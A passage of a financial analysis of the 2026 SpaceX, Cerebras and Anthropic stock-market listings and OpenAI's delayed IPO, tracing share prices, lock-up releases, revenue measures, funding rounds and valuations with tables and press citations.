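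On 15 July the price fell below $135 for the first time. Analysts told Reuters that investors were taking profits, reconsidering the valuation and closing very optimistic bets. Investors were also worried about a possible Federal Reserve interest rate increase and about companies borrowing to pay for AI, as SpaceX had done by selling $25 billion of bonds in June. Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers added that no recent news had reminded people why they had bought the stock.

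Insiders took no part in this selling because their lock-ups still applied. The sellers were investors who had bought in the IPO or afterwards, and short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The July decline therefore suggests that outside investors were reluctant to hold the stock.

SpaceX's stock kept falling through July. Condon (2026) wrote in *SpaceX stock has lost half its value* that investors feared Musk had oversold the company's prospects, and that they expected volatile trading once insiders could sell.

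### The first results and the first lock-up release

SpaceX published its first quarterly results as a public company on 4 August, after the market closed. The shares had risen 9.4% during the day in anticipation. Revenue rose 92% from a year earlier to $7.81 billion, above the $6.93 billion that analysts expected, but the shares fell more than 8% in late trading.

Most reports blamed spending. SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, up from $2.8 billion a year earlier, and executives said to expect at least as much in future, according to Semafor. The quarter's spending was more than twice its revenue and, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026), billions of dollars above analysts' forecasts. The company replied that its AI spending turned into revenue within a year. FXEmpire reported that the shares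 were trading at $116.79 by the following evening, so they had lost most of the gain.

The results also started the release of locked-up shares. From 6 August, employees and some early investors could sell up to 20% of their restricted holdings, or 911.5 million shares. They could have sold another 10% if the stock had closed more than 30% above the offer price, or above $175.50, on at least five of the ten trading days before the results (Quartz, 2026), but SpaceX was trading far below that level.

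About 640 million shares were already trading, so the release could more than double the float, to around 12% of the company. Two experts quoted in Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) expected downward pressure on the price. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said many holders needed to sell because they had pledged their stock to buy homes and other things. Jay Ritter, whose IPO statistics appear above, thought a small further dip was quite possible. But he said short sellers would eventually have to buy shares back, which would support the price.

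The shares rose on 6 August, and MoneyWeek's *SpaceX share price crashes back to earth following results* reported no rush to sell. This suggests that the release itself mattered less than the weeks of waiting for it. The small float may still have mattered earlier, since investors had known the date and could sell ahead of it, and the price had already halved from its peak.

By early September the calm had ended, and Holloway (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak* that the shares were again below half their peak. They recovered to almost $148 by 23 October, but a week of selling across AI stocks then took them to 28 cents below the offer price. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026) linked that week's fall to reports that Goldman Sachs clients had become net sellers of AI shares.

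By 27 November the price was $127.44, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). That was 6% below the offer price and 21% below the first day's close.

Many more SpaceX shares were due to reach the market. The 180-day lock-up ends in the second week of December, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026) cited estimates that about 58% of the company could then trade. Axios put the figure at nearly 50% and said it would not be reached until June 2027. On either estimate, trading in a minority of the shares still set the price in November.

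### SpaceX becomes the test

By June, commentators were treating SpaceX as the test for OpenAI and Anthropic. Dina called the listing a stress test and expected it to give venture funds their first large payout in years. Valor Equity Partners, an early backer, held about 4% of SpaceX, worth almost $70 billion at the offer price. It could pass money on to investors who might put it into other startups.

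Assessments of SpaceX's debut depended heavily on when they were made. On 17 June, with the shares up 49%, 24/7 Wall St. said SpaceX had passed its first test "with flying colors". On 3 August, Axios wrote that the debut looked more and more like a cautionary tale for Anthropic and OpenAI. Hardly any news about SpaceX's business had come out between those dates. A year earlier, CoreWeave's weak start had misled people in the opposite direction, towards pessimism.

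SpaceX was closer than Cerebras to OpenAI and Anthropic in size, but not in business. No other company sells both rocket launches and satellite internet, and many people bought SpaceX shares because of Musk. A fall in the share price could mean that investors had lost faith in AI spending or just in SpaceX.

The listing did show that investors could supply $75 billion at once. Justus Parmar, whose firm Fortuna Investments owned SpaceX shares, said in July that Musk had got his $85 billion, and that 30 days of trading mattered much less than what the company did with the money. That is a fair view for a company deciding whether to list, but funds that had lost money on one giant offering had reason to demand a lower price in the next.

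Kedrosky and others thought the market might have begun to turn against AI stocks with the SpaceX IPO, because investors sold their best performers, especially chip stocks, to buy SpaceX. He expected the same to happen when Anthropic and OpenAI listed, if they also sold only a small fraction of their shares. Braun and Larrain found a similar effect in emerging markets, and chip stocks did fall sharply after June. But investors were also worried about debt and interest rates in those weeks, and Kedrosky's account relies on the order of events. Confirming it would require records of which investors sold which stocks.

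### OpenAI moves its listing to 2027

On 8 June, during SpaceX's roadshow, OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft IPO filing to the SEC, but it set no date for the listing. Bloomberg reported on 26 June that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027, which could mean listing after Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). That was 17% more than the $852 billion private investors had agreed to in March. Press reports also said advisers had pointed to SpaceX's volatile share price and OpenAI's finances. Three days before the Bloomberg report, SpaceX's shares had given up their gains since the debut.

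The news hurt other companies more visibly than OpenAI. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13%. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped. But CNBC reported that OpenAI had not yet met potential IPO investors, so it had no firm timetable.

Altman explained the postponement in an interview with Fortune on 11 September. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." Asked whether the listing would come in 2027 instead of 2026, he replied, "I would say not 2026." A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were moving too fast and irresponsibly.

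The headline of *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) also said that markets weren't the cause. Altman didn't go quite that far in the published quotations. He gave safety as the reason and said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list, but he didn't discuss share prices. Garfinkle took the safety concerns seriously, but wondered whether it was easier to talk about future fears than about present problems.

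### The shrinking funding round

Without an IPO, OpenAI turned to private investors again. The terms became public through a series of reports based on anonymous sources:

| Date of report | Reported by | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Reuters | About $30 billion at more than $1.4 trillion |
| 30 October | Financial Times | About $20 billion at $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | Bloomberg | About $11 billion received |
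| 1 December | Financial Times | Up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, with more time to commit |

Reuters reported that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's IPO because both companies wanted money from similar investors. According to an account of the report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *OpenAI加速融资300亿美元，力争抢在Anthropic IPO前锁定资金* (2026), OpenAI had met sovereign wealth funds and long-term investors in the same week as Anthropic's investor day.

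The valuation of OpenAI's funding round was cut first. Dina (2026) reported the lower figure on 25 October in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, quoting sources who called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. The Financial Times then reported the smaller fundraising target, after some investors had reduced their commitments during the sell-off in AI stocks. Dina (2026) also noted, in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, that the largest backers were likely to come from the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI would get an option to lease computing capacity. These backers may therefore have been investing partly to win OpenAI as a customer.

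CNBC confirmed the reduced target the next day, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), so the figures don't depend on one newspaper's sources.

*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the fullest account, a Financial Times report of 1 December based on interviews with six people familiar with the fundraising. OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest in the round and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

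The same article reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the third quarter, including the cost of stock given to employees. Anthropic had lost $567 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) cautioned that Anthropic's figure came from its prospectus and OpenAI's from journalists' sources. It also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, $11 billion would last about three months.

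OpenAI was not about to run out of money, since investors had committed $122 billion in March. It told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter, and it forecast to investors that revenue would reach $105 billion in 2027, three times the 2026 figure. Investors who believed that forecast would have found a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 12 times forecast 2027 sales, fairly cheap for a company growing that fast. Many evidently didn't believe it, or thought the losses would grow as well.

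### Why OpenAI waited

Safety is the only reason Altman gave on the record, but the events he was referring to can't have started the delay, because reports of a postponement to 2027 had appeared in late June, more than two months earlier. Coxon had also resigned from Anthropic, not OpenAI, and Anthropic still listed in November. The public alarm may well have strengthened the case for waiting, since a company that expects new rules might prefer to know them before it writes a prospectus.

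OpenAI's lawsuits could have had a similar effect, because a prospectus must describe serious legal risks. But neither Altman nor the sources in these reports mentioned the lawsuits when explaining the decision, so there is no direct evidence that they mattered.

Market conditions match the timing better. SpaceX's shares were falling when the first reports appeared, and AI stocks were falling again when investors cut their commitments in October. Yet Anthropic went ahead in the same market, although at a lower valuation than it first hoped for, so poor conditions made a listing less attractive but not impossible.

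This leaves price and finances, which are hard to separate. A company with large losses can usually still go public if its owners accept a low enough price, but according to the June account, Altman would not. Some of the reasons for waiting also predated the year's large debuts, as the finance chief's earlier warning shows. The size of the losses is the clearest difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's prospectus would have made its losses public.

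The $1 trillion target explains less of the postponement than it seems to, because by October OpenAI was asking private investors for a valuation 25% higher, and some had agreed, yet it did not bring the IPO forward. But the $11 billion bought less than 1% of OpenAI, and a few willing buyers can support a high price for so small a stake. A public offering would have needed many more buyers, and the Financial Times's sources doubted that those buyers would pay as much.

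OpenAI most likely postponed its listing because its owners wanted more than public investors would have paid for a company with such large losses, and because SpaceX's fall made them more cautious. This explanation relies mostly on unnamed sources, some of whom had shares to sell or fees to earn.

None of these accounts describes Cerebras as a factor in OpenAI's decision. The advisers who cited a recent example of what could go wrong used SpaceX, which was closer to OpenAI in size and whose shares had fallen more recently. The decision mattered more to Cerebras than Cerebras's share price did to OpenAI.

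## Cerebras's shares after the debut

Cerebras's shares closed at $105.36 on 4 December 2026, 43% below the offer price and 66% below the first day's close. Prices marked "about" are calculated from published percentages.

| Date | Closing price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | $311.07 | +68% |
| 15 May | $279.72 | +51% |
| 25 June | about $165 | −11% |
| Early October | $166.43 | −10% |
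| 6 November | about $90 | −51% |
| 11 November | about $101 | −45% |
| 27 November | $94.24 | −49% |
| 30 November | $99.56 | −46% |
| 3 December | $128.03 | −31% |
| 4 December | $105.36 | −43% |

### Below the offer price within six weeks

The shares fell 10% on their second day of trading, to $279.72, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Shares Fall Back After Whirlwind IPO Debut*. Cerebras published its first quarterly results as a public company on 23 June, after the market closed. Revenue grew 94% from a year earlier to $193.4 million, and the company's sales forecast for 2026 was higher than analysts expected. The shares still fell more than 9% in after-hours trading, according to Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* (2026). They lost about 20% on 24 June, their largest one-day fall until then, and another 7.6% on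 25 June.

Cerebras's shares reportedly fell because the company forecast lower profit margins. It expected its core gross margin, the percentage of sales left after the direct costs of its machines and cloud service, to drop from 46.5% to between 36% and 38% in the second quarter. It also forecast an operating loss of 28% to 32% of sales for the year. Chip shares had already been falling on worries about future demand, according to 杨 (2026), in *Cerebras两日一度暴跌30%！AI芯片“高预期”反噬，业绩指引难填估值鸿沟*.

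The shares first fell below the $185 offer price on 24 June and had closed below it by 25 June at the latest. 杨 put the 25 June close at almost 50% below the close on the first day of trading. The $166.43 close in early October came more than three months after the shares first closed below the offer price.

The margin forecast explains only part of the decline. The same percentages imply a price of roughly $210 to $230 just before the results, so more than half of the fall from $311 came before Cerebras published any quarterly figures. The forecast also proved too low. In August Cerebras (2026) reported a second-quarter core gross margin of 41% and cut its forecast operating loss for the year to between 17% and 19% of sales. If margins had been investors' main worry, this should have raised the share price, but in early October it was still close to its late-June level.

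The fall probably came too late to deprive OpenAI of any shares under its warrant. OpenAI would earn one block of 5.6 million shares if Cerebras's 30-day average market value exceeded $40 billion, or about $182 a share. Cerebras had traded above that level for almost six weeks, so OpenAI had almost certainly earned the block by the end of June. The block was worth $587 million at the 4 December close.

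### Reported revenue and "core" revenue

Cerebras publishes two revenue figures. Reported revenue follows US accounting rules, while core revenue is the company's own measure and differs in two ways.

First, core revenue excludes "pass-through" revenue, which customers pay Cerebras to cover data center costs it takes on for them. Cerebras makes almost no profit on this. In the second quarter it received $14.5 million and spent $14.1 million.

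Second, core revenue adds back the part of the customers' warrants that accounting rules make Cerebras subtract from its sales. The company's second-quarter release gives the full calculation, which also yields the first-quarter figures. The third-quarter pass-through figure below is the amount needed to make the published totals agree.

| 2026, in millions | Reported revenue | Minus pass-through | Plus warrants | Core revenue | Growth, reported / core |
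|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $193.4 | $4.1 | $2.1 | $191.3 | 94% / 92% |
| Second quarter | $180.1 | $14.5 | $44.3 | $209.9 | 74% / 103% |
| Third quarter | $210.8 | $16.3 | $36.4 | $230.9 | 55% / 70% |

Leaving out pass-through revenue is reasonable, because it is a poor measure of demand for Cerebras's products. Ignoring the deduction for warrants is harder to justify. Cerebras argues that the deduction involves no cash and depends on how accountants value the warrants. But if the company had given OpenAI a cash rebate, it could hardly have ignored that when reporting its sales. Paying in shares shifts the cost to the other shareholders, who each end up owning a smaller part of the company. The deductions will also continue, since Cerebras still had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet at the end of June, most of which it will subtract from future revenue.

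The company's core profit figures also leave out stock awards to employees. In the second quarter, this turned a net loss of $450.5 million into a core net loss of $6.9 million.

### The October report and the fall in AI shares

In October, news that a fast OpenAI service ran on Nvidia chips raised doubts about Cerebras's main selling point, its speed. If Nvidia's chips were fast enough, OpenAI would have less reason to use its option to buy another 1,250 megawatts.

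The news did not change OpenAI's existing agreement to buy 750 megawatts. On 12 November, after the report came out, Cerebras raised its 2026 forecast and said it expected revenue to triple in 2027. The report was therefore a better reason to doubt growth after the current contract than to expect lower sales in the next year or two.

AI shares in general were also falling. Nvidia closed on 11 November about 29% below its October peak, after falling 6.9% since 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). That puts it about 24% below the peak on 6 November, which is the most it could have fallen since early October. Cerebras fell about 46% over the same period. A 24% fall would have left its shares at about $127 instead of $90.

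A fall the size of Nvidia's explains at most about half of Cerebras's decline in those weeks. The rest could reflect the OpenAI report, but investors also tend to sell young, unprofitable companies more heavily when they sell a whole sector. OpenAI's investors were reducing their commitments at the time, which was another reason to worry about Cerebras's largest contract. There is no reliable way to divide the decline among these causes.

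### The last locked-up shares

Once the last lock-up restrictions ended in November, roughly 220 million shares could trade, about six times as many as on the first day.

A standard 180-day lock-up counted from the pricing would have ended on Monday 9 November. Cerebras's shares rose 12.7% between the closes on 6 and 11 November, which suggests that holders did not rush to sell. Nvidia's shares fell over the same period, but the comparison is imperfect because Nvidia was facing questions about export controls and would soon name an interim chief executive.

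The lock-up may still have hurt the share price, despite the rise. Investors had known the schedule since May and could sell before more shares became available, and the stock had just reached its lowest price since the IPO. Short sellers who had bet on heavy selling may then have bought back stock when it didn't happen. SpaceX's shares had also fallen before their first lock-up release in August and risen on the day.

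### Better forecasts, lower price

Cerebras's third-quarter revenue was $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier, and its loss was $0.67 a share. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reported that revenue had narrowly missed analysts' forecast of $214.7 million. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reported that core revenue of $230.9 million had beaten the same forecast.

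The second comparison is the right one because Cerebras had forecast core revenue of $214 million to $216 million in August, so analysts were almost certainly estimating core revenue too. Core revenue beat their estimate by 7.5%. Comparing the loss with the $0.14 a share that analysts expected probably also mixes two measures, which makes the loss look more alarming than it should. Stock awards cost $155.1 million in the quarter, or about 70 cents a share, which is more than the loss itself.

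The company's forecast for 2026 core revenue rose twice:

| Date of forecast | Core revenue expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 23 June | $855–865 million |
| 12 August | $880–890 million |
| 12 November | $940–960 million |

Cerebras also expected fourth-quarter revenue of $310 million to $330 million, above the $271.2 million analysts had forecast. In November it signed Microsoft as a cloud customer. Chief executive Andrew Feldman told CNBC that revenue from the deal could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

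None of this lifted the shares for long. They closed at $94.24 on 27 November, about 7% lower than on the day before the results.

Almost all of Cerebras's growth in third-quarter revenue came from OpenAI, which is one reason for caution. OpenAI provided about 34% of the quarter's revenue, or $72 million, and all other customers provided $139 million. A year earlier, before OpenAI signed its contract, Cerebras's total revenue was about $136 million. Revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell 29%.

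The main change since May was that investors paid less for each dollar of expected sales. At the first day's close, Cerebras's outstanding shares were worth about 80 times the $828 million in 2026 sales that analysts expected. By 4 December they were worth about 27 times the company's own, higher forecast. Opinions still differed on whether the shares were cheap. *Cerebras stürzt 80 % ab* (2026) relayed a late-November Seeking Alpha article that described an "enormous mispricing opportunity". A week later, after the shares had jumped by about a quarter, the research site GuruFocus called the valuation rich.

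### Up on Nvidia, down on OpenAI

Cerebras's shares jumped after it announced a partnership with Nvidia on 1 December. Nvidia's systems will process the user's prompt and Cerebras's will generate the answer, where their speed helps most. The shares had closed at $99.56 the day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026), and reached $128.03 by 3 December.

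Tom O'Malley of Barclays said the deal helped disprove the view that Cerebras's product was a "flash in the pan", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). Barclays had worked on Cerebras's IPO, so O'Malley was not impartial. But the partnership resolves part of October's worry, because Nvidia would have little reason to offer a joint system if its own chips generated answers just as quickly. The deal's financial value is unknown because the companies disclosed neither prices nor quantities.

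On 4 December the shares fell 17.7%, erasing about two-thirds of their gain from earlier that week. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter and roughly unchanged in two months. Other AI and chip shares fell too, and weak US employment figures also weighed on the market that day.

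Altmann (2026), in *Cerebras Aktie*, points out that nothing in the report suggests a change to OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. A company can keep buying computing capacity while its revenue stalls, but not indefinitely without new money, which investors had just been reluctant to provide. A fall of nearly 18% seems large for a missed internal target at another company, but less so when that company supplies a third of Cerebras's revenue and nearly all of its growth.

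### What three buyers earned

The results below assume that each buyer held the shares throughout.

| Bought at | Price | By 15 May | By early October | By 30 November | By 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $185.00 | +51% | −10% | −46% | −43% |
| First close | $311.07 | −10% | −46% | −68% | −66% |
| Opening | $350.00 | −20% | −52% | −72% | −70% |

Someone who invested $10,000 in Cerebras at the opening price had $3,010 left on 4 December and would need the shares to more than triple to break even. The same sum invested at the offer price was worth $5,695.

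Funds that received shares at $185 made 68% if they sold at the first close and lost 43% if they held until December. Underwriters discourage such quick sales, known as flipping.

If all the offer-price buyers had sold at the first close, they would have gained $4.35 billion, and the people who bought their 34.5 million shares would have lost $7.1 billion by 4 December. The first-day demand was real, since buyers paid $311 or more a share with their own money. But it set the price for a small number of shares, and within six weeks investors could buy as many as they wanted for little more than half that price.

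The later prices also cast doubt on the $185 offer price, which had looked far too low in May. Funds agreed to pay it when most of the company's shares were locked up. Once nearly all the shares could trade, investors were willing to hold them only at a much lower price. Ownership records would be needed to show whether the original funds had sold or still held their shares at a loss.

Cerebras benefited from going public in May, when it raised $6.38 billion by selling 34.5 million shares. At the 4 December price, it would have had to sell 60.6 million shares to raise the same amount.

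## Anthropic's November listing in a falling market

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced an $81.3 billion IPO, the largest ever, exceeding SpaceX's in June. By then Cerebras was trading at little more than half its offer price, and SpaceX had ended October slightly below its own.

### Eleven working days after Cerebras

On 1 June, 18 days after Cerebras began trading, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. Companies usually spend months preparing such a draft, so Anthropic had probably started work before Cerebras's debut. Bloomberg had reported in March that Anthropic was talking to banks about an October listing.

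Cerebras's debut could have influenced Anthropic's smaller decision about whether to submit a nearly finished draft filing. Submitting it committed the company to very little. Anthropic said the filing gave it "the option to go public" and that any offering would depend on market conditions.

Other events explain the date at least as well. Four days earlier, Anthropic had announced the completion of a funding round it had been considering since the spring, in which private investors were putting in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI was also close to filing, and did so a week later. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* treated the rivalry between the two companies as the motive.

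Almost five months passed before Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. SpaceX had taken about seven weeks. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* had outlined a schedule with a public filing in the week of 8 September and a roadshow from 23 September. One advantage of filing later was that the prospectus could cover results through September.

Anthropic then began its roadshow on 10 November, 15 days after the public filing, which was the earliest the rules allowed. Cerebras had traded below its offer price for most of the time since late June, so its success in May can hardly have been Anthropic's reason for going ahead in November.

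### From $2 trillion to $70 a share

Investors at first expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) published much more modest terms of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. AI shares had been falling for weeks, so the company and its banks had good reason to start with a low price.

The range fell short of $2 trillion by an amount that depends on whether one counts only outstanding shares or all fully diluted shares. Cerebras's valuation depended on the same choice. Published valuations imply about 13.2 billion shares outstanding and about 18.1 billion fully diluted.

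| Price per share | Value of outstanding shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| $70–$78 (first range) | $0.92–1.03 trillion | $1.27–1.41 trillion |
| $83 (offer price) | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

If the $2 trillion was a fully diluted figure, the value implied by the first price range was about 30% to 37% lower. The offer price closed part of that gap. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, gave the fully diluted value as $1.5 trillion and compared it with May's $965 billion. That is a rise of 55%, or about 45% excluding the roughly $105 billion in cash that Anthropic was raising.

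### More shares, not a much higher price

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the offer price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares. This raised $17 billion more than selling the original 825 million shares at $78, the top of the price range. About $12 billion of the difference came from the 155 million extra shares at $78 each, and the other $5 billion from the higher price.

Cerebras had done the opposite in May, when it raised its price by half and added hardly any shares. Anthropic's choice left less unmet demand to push up the price the next morning. The underwriters also bought all 147 million shares in their over-allotment option, which brought the publicly held portion of the company to about 8.5%. SpaceX had sold just under 5%, including its over-allotment shares.

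The size of the offering depends on what one includes:

| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares sold on 18 November | $81.3 billion |
| With the over-allotment option | $93.5 billion |
| With the option and a private sale to seven companies | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic itself received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold the remaining 23.6 million shares and kept the money.

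### Chip companies and small investors

The private sale raised $26.0 billion. Anthropic (2026) listed the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They paid the same $83 a share as the public but received a separate class of stock.

These companies make chips or memory, or rent out computing power, so they gain when Anthropic has money to spend on data centers. They could reasonably pay more for the shares than an investor with no such interest. They bought 313,253,007 shares, almost exactly $26 billion divided by $83, which suggests that they had promised a fixed sum whatever the price. If so, their purchase is weak evidence that $83 was a fair price.

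Their money still helped, because without it Anthropic would have had to sell another 313 million shares to ordinary investors to raise the same total, in a week when many of them were selling AI stocks. Buyers generally can't resell unregistered shares like these to the public immediately, so the private sale added nothing to the float in the first days.

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the IPO for individual investors. That was as many as 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion. The newsletter Moveable Feed's *The AI Boom Meets Its First Serious Reckoning* (2026) put individuals' orders at $115 billion to $120 billion and institutions' orders at more than $500 billion, but named no source. If the figures are right, investors ordered between seven and eight times the shares on sale, compared with nearly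 four times for SpaceX and more than 20 times for Cerebras.

Some brokers discouraged individuals from selling quickly. Fidelity bars customers from later IPOs for six months if they sell within 15 days, and permanently after a third offense, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026). Robinhood may block customers who sell within 30 days, but Schwab had no such rule for Anthropic.

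### The first day

The shares opened at $111.50 just before noon on Thursday 19 November, 34% above the offer price. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic was worth $2 trillion for a few minutes, as investors had once expected. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that the price fell close to $97 within about half an hour. The shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

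The money left on the table was:

980,000,000 × ($97.17 − $83.00) = $13.9 billion

Anthropic left $16.0 billion on the table, including the over-allotment shares. SpaceX left $14.4 billion before its over-allotment shares, so the two largest IPOs on record cost their sellers about the same by this measure. The seven companies in the private sale had a paper gain of another $4.4 billion.

The first-day rise of 17% was small for an offering priced above its range. The offer price was 12% above the middle of the range, which by Lowry and Schwert's estimate adds about 11 percentage points to the first-day return. Adding this to Ritter's averages for offerings priced within their range gives an expected return of 23% to 32%. The gain was slightly above that at the open and below it at the close. The larger float and the falling market probably both reduced the return, but one day's trading isn't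 enough to separate their effects.

*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq composite was up more than 1% soon after Anthropic's shares began trading. The index closed down 2.3%, and the S&P 500 fell 2% to 7,175. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) cited a Guardian report that the main US indexes were at seven-month lows. The Nasdaq composite and the S&P 500 had both closed at record highs on the day of Cerebras's debut.

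### Why the market was falling

Investors had hoped Anthropic's IPO would end the decline. *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026), a CNBC article reprinted by Ya Libnan, said they had looked forward to it as a "clearing event" after months of choppy trading.

Investors had several worries. Spending on AI was on course to pass $1 trillion that year by some estimates, and they doubted it would pay off soon enough. Borrowing costs were rising for the companies that build data centers, and politicians who had campaigned against data centers were about to take control of Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid a scandal. On the day itself, a short seller alleged that AMD technology had reached companies on a US blacklist, and a congressional committee released documents about chip sales to China that raised the prospect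 of stricter export controls. AMD, which said it complied with US law, fell more than 7%.

Friday was worse. Nvidia and AMD each lost more than 13%, and the S&P 500 and the Dow fell to 10% below their October peaks.

Paul Kedrosky predicted in the summer that investors would sell chip stocks to buy Anthropic, as he thought they had for SpaceX. The timing fits, but trading experts told CNBC that the market had problems beyond Anthropic drawing money out of other shares. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $83 IPO*, also pointed out that the fall began before Anthropic listed. Kedrosky's explanation also looks incomplete because the public paid $93.5 billion for Anthropic shares, while companies on the Nasdaq lost about $4 trillion in value.

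### Five cents above the offer price

Anthropic's shares fell as low as $83.05 on Friday and closed at $88.91, down 8.5%. Investors who bought at Thursday's open had lost 20% in two days, while funds that paid the offer price were still up 7%.

*The Blame Game Has Begun Over Anthropic's Turbulent Trading Debut* (Driebusch, Clark and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that investors and others blamed the turbulent debut on poor planning by the banks and on fund managers angry at being shut out of the offering. Anthropic and its advisers knew they were listing during the worst turbulence yet in AI stocks.

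The banks had also given up their main way to support the price, which was to buy back the over-allotment shares if the price fell below $83. By Friday morning they had instead taken all 147 million of those shares from the company. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley had closed the position meant to stabilize the stock. This probably made little difference on Friday, because the price never fell below $83 and the banks would have lost money buying above it. But it left the shares with less protection if the fall continued.

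### The rebound

| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, lowest point | $83.05 | +0.1% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| Highest point reported on 3 December | $123.18 | +48% |
| Close reported on 3 December | $119.68 | +44% |
| 8 December | about $117 | +40% |

The two prices reported on 3 December come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026) reported that the shares had gained 34% in the week to 2 December, and mentioned optimistic analysts and the coming launch of futures on the stock. Cerebras rose by about as much over the same days, helped by its partnership with Nvidia. Even the buyers who had paid $111.50 at the opening were ahead again.

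The last figure in the table, a market value of about $905 billion, comes from *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026). It can't be right for the whole company, because at $117 a share the outstanding stock was worth more than $1.5 trillion. It probably leaves out some classes of shares.

Less than three weeks of trading is a short record, and SpaceX was also well above its offer price at the same stage. Most Anthropic shares were still under lock-up. Index funds had yet to do much of their buying, though such purchases had not kept SpaceX's price up. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Since only about 8.5% of the company was trading, Intropic must have meant 30% of the float, or roughly 340 million shares.

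### What to compare Anthropic with

No AI developer of Anthropic's size had listed before, so investors had no close comparison. Many used the company's own revenue, which grew so quickly that the choice of period changed the answer completely. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. At the fully diluted offer value of $1.5 trillion:

| Measure of revenue | Amount | Value as a multiple of revenue |
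|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 326 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.4 billion | 46 |
| Annualized rate in May 2026 | $47 billion | 32 |

Reuters calculated that the shares were trading at about 40 times the previous 12 months' sales. Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management said the price "assumes years of rapid growth" and advised waiting for the company's public results.

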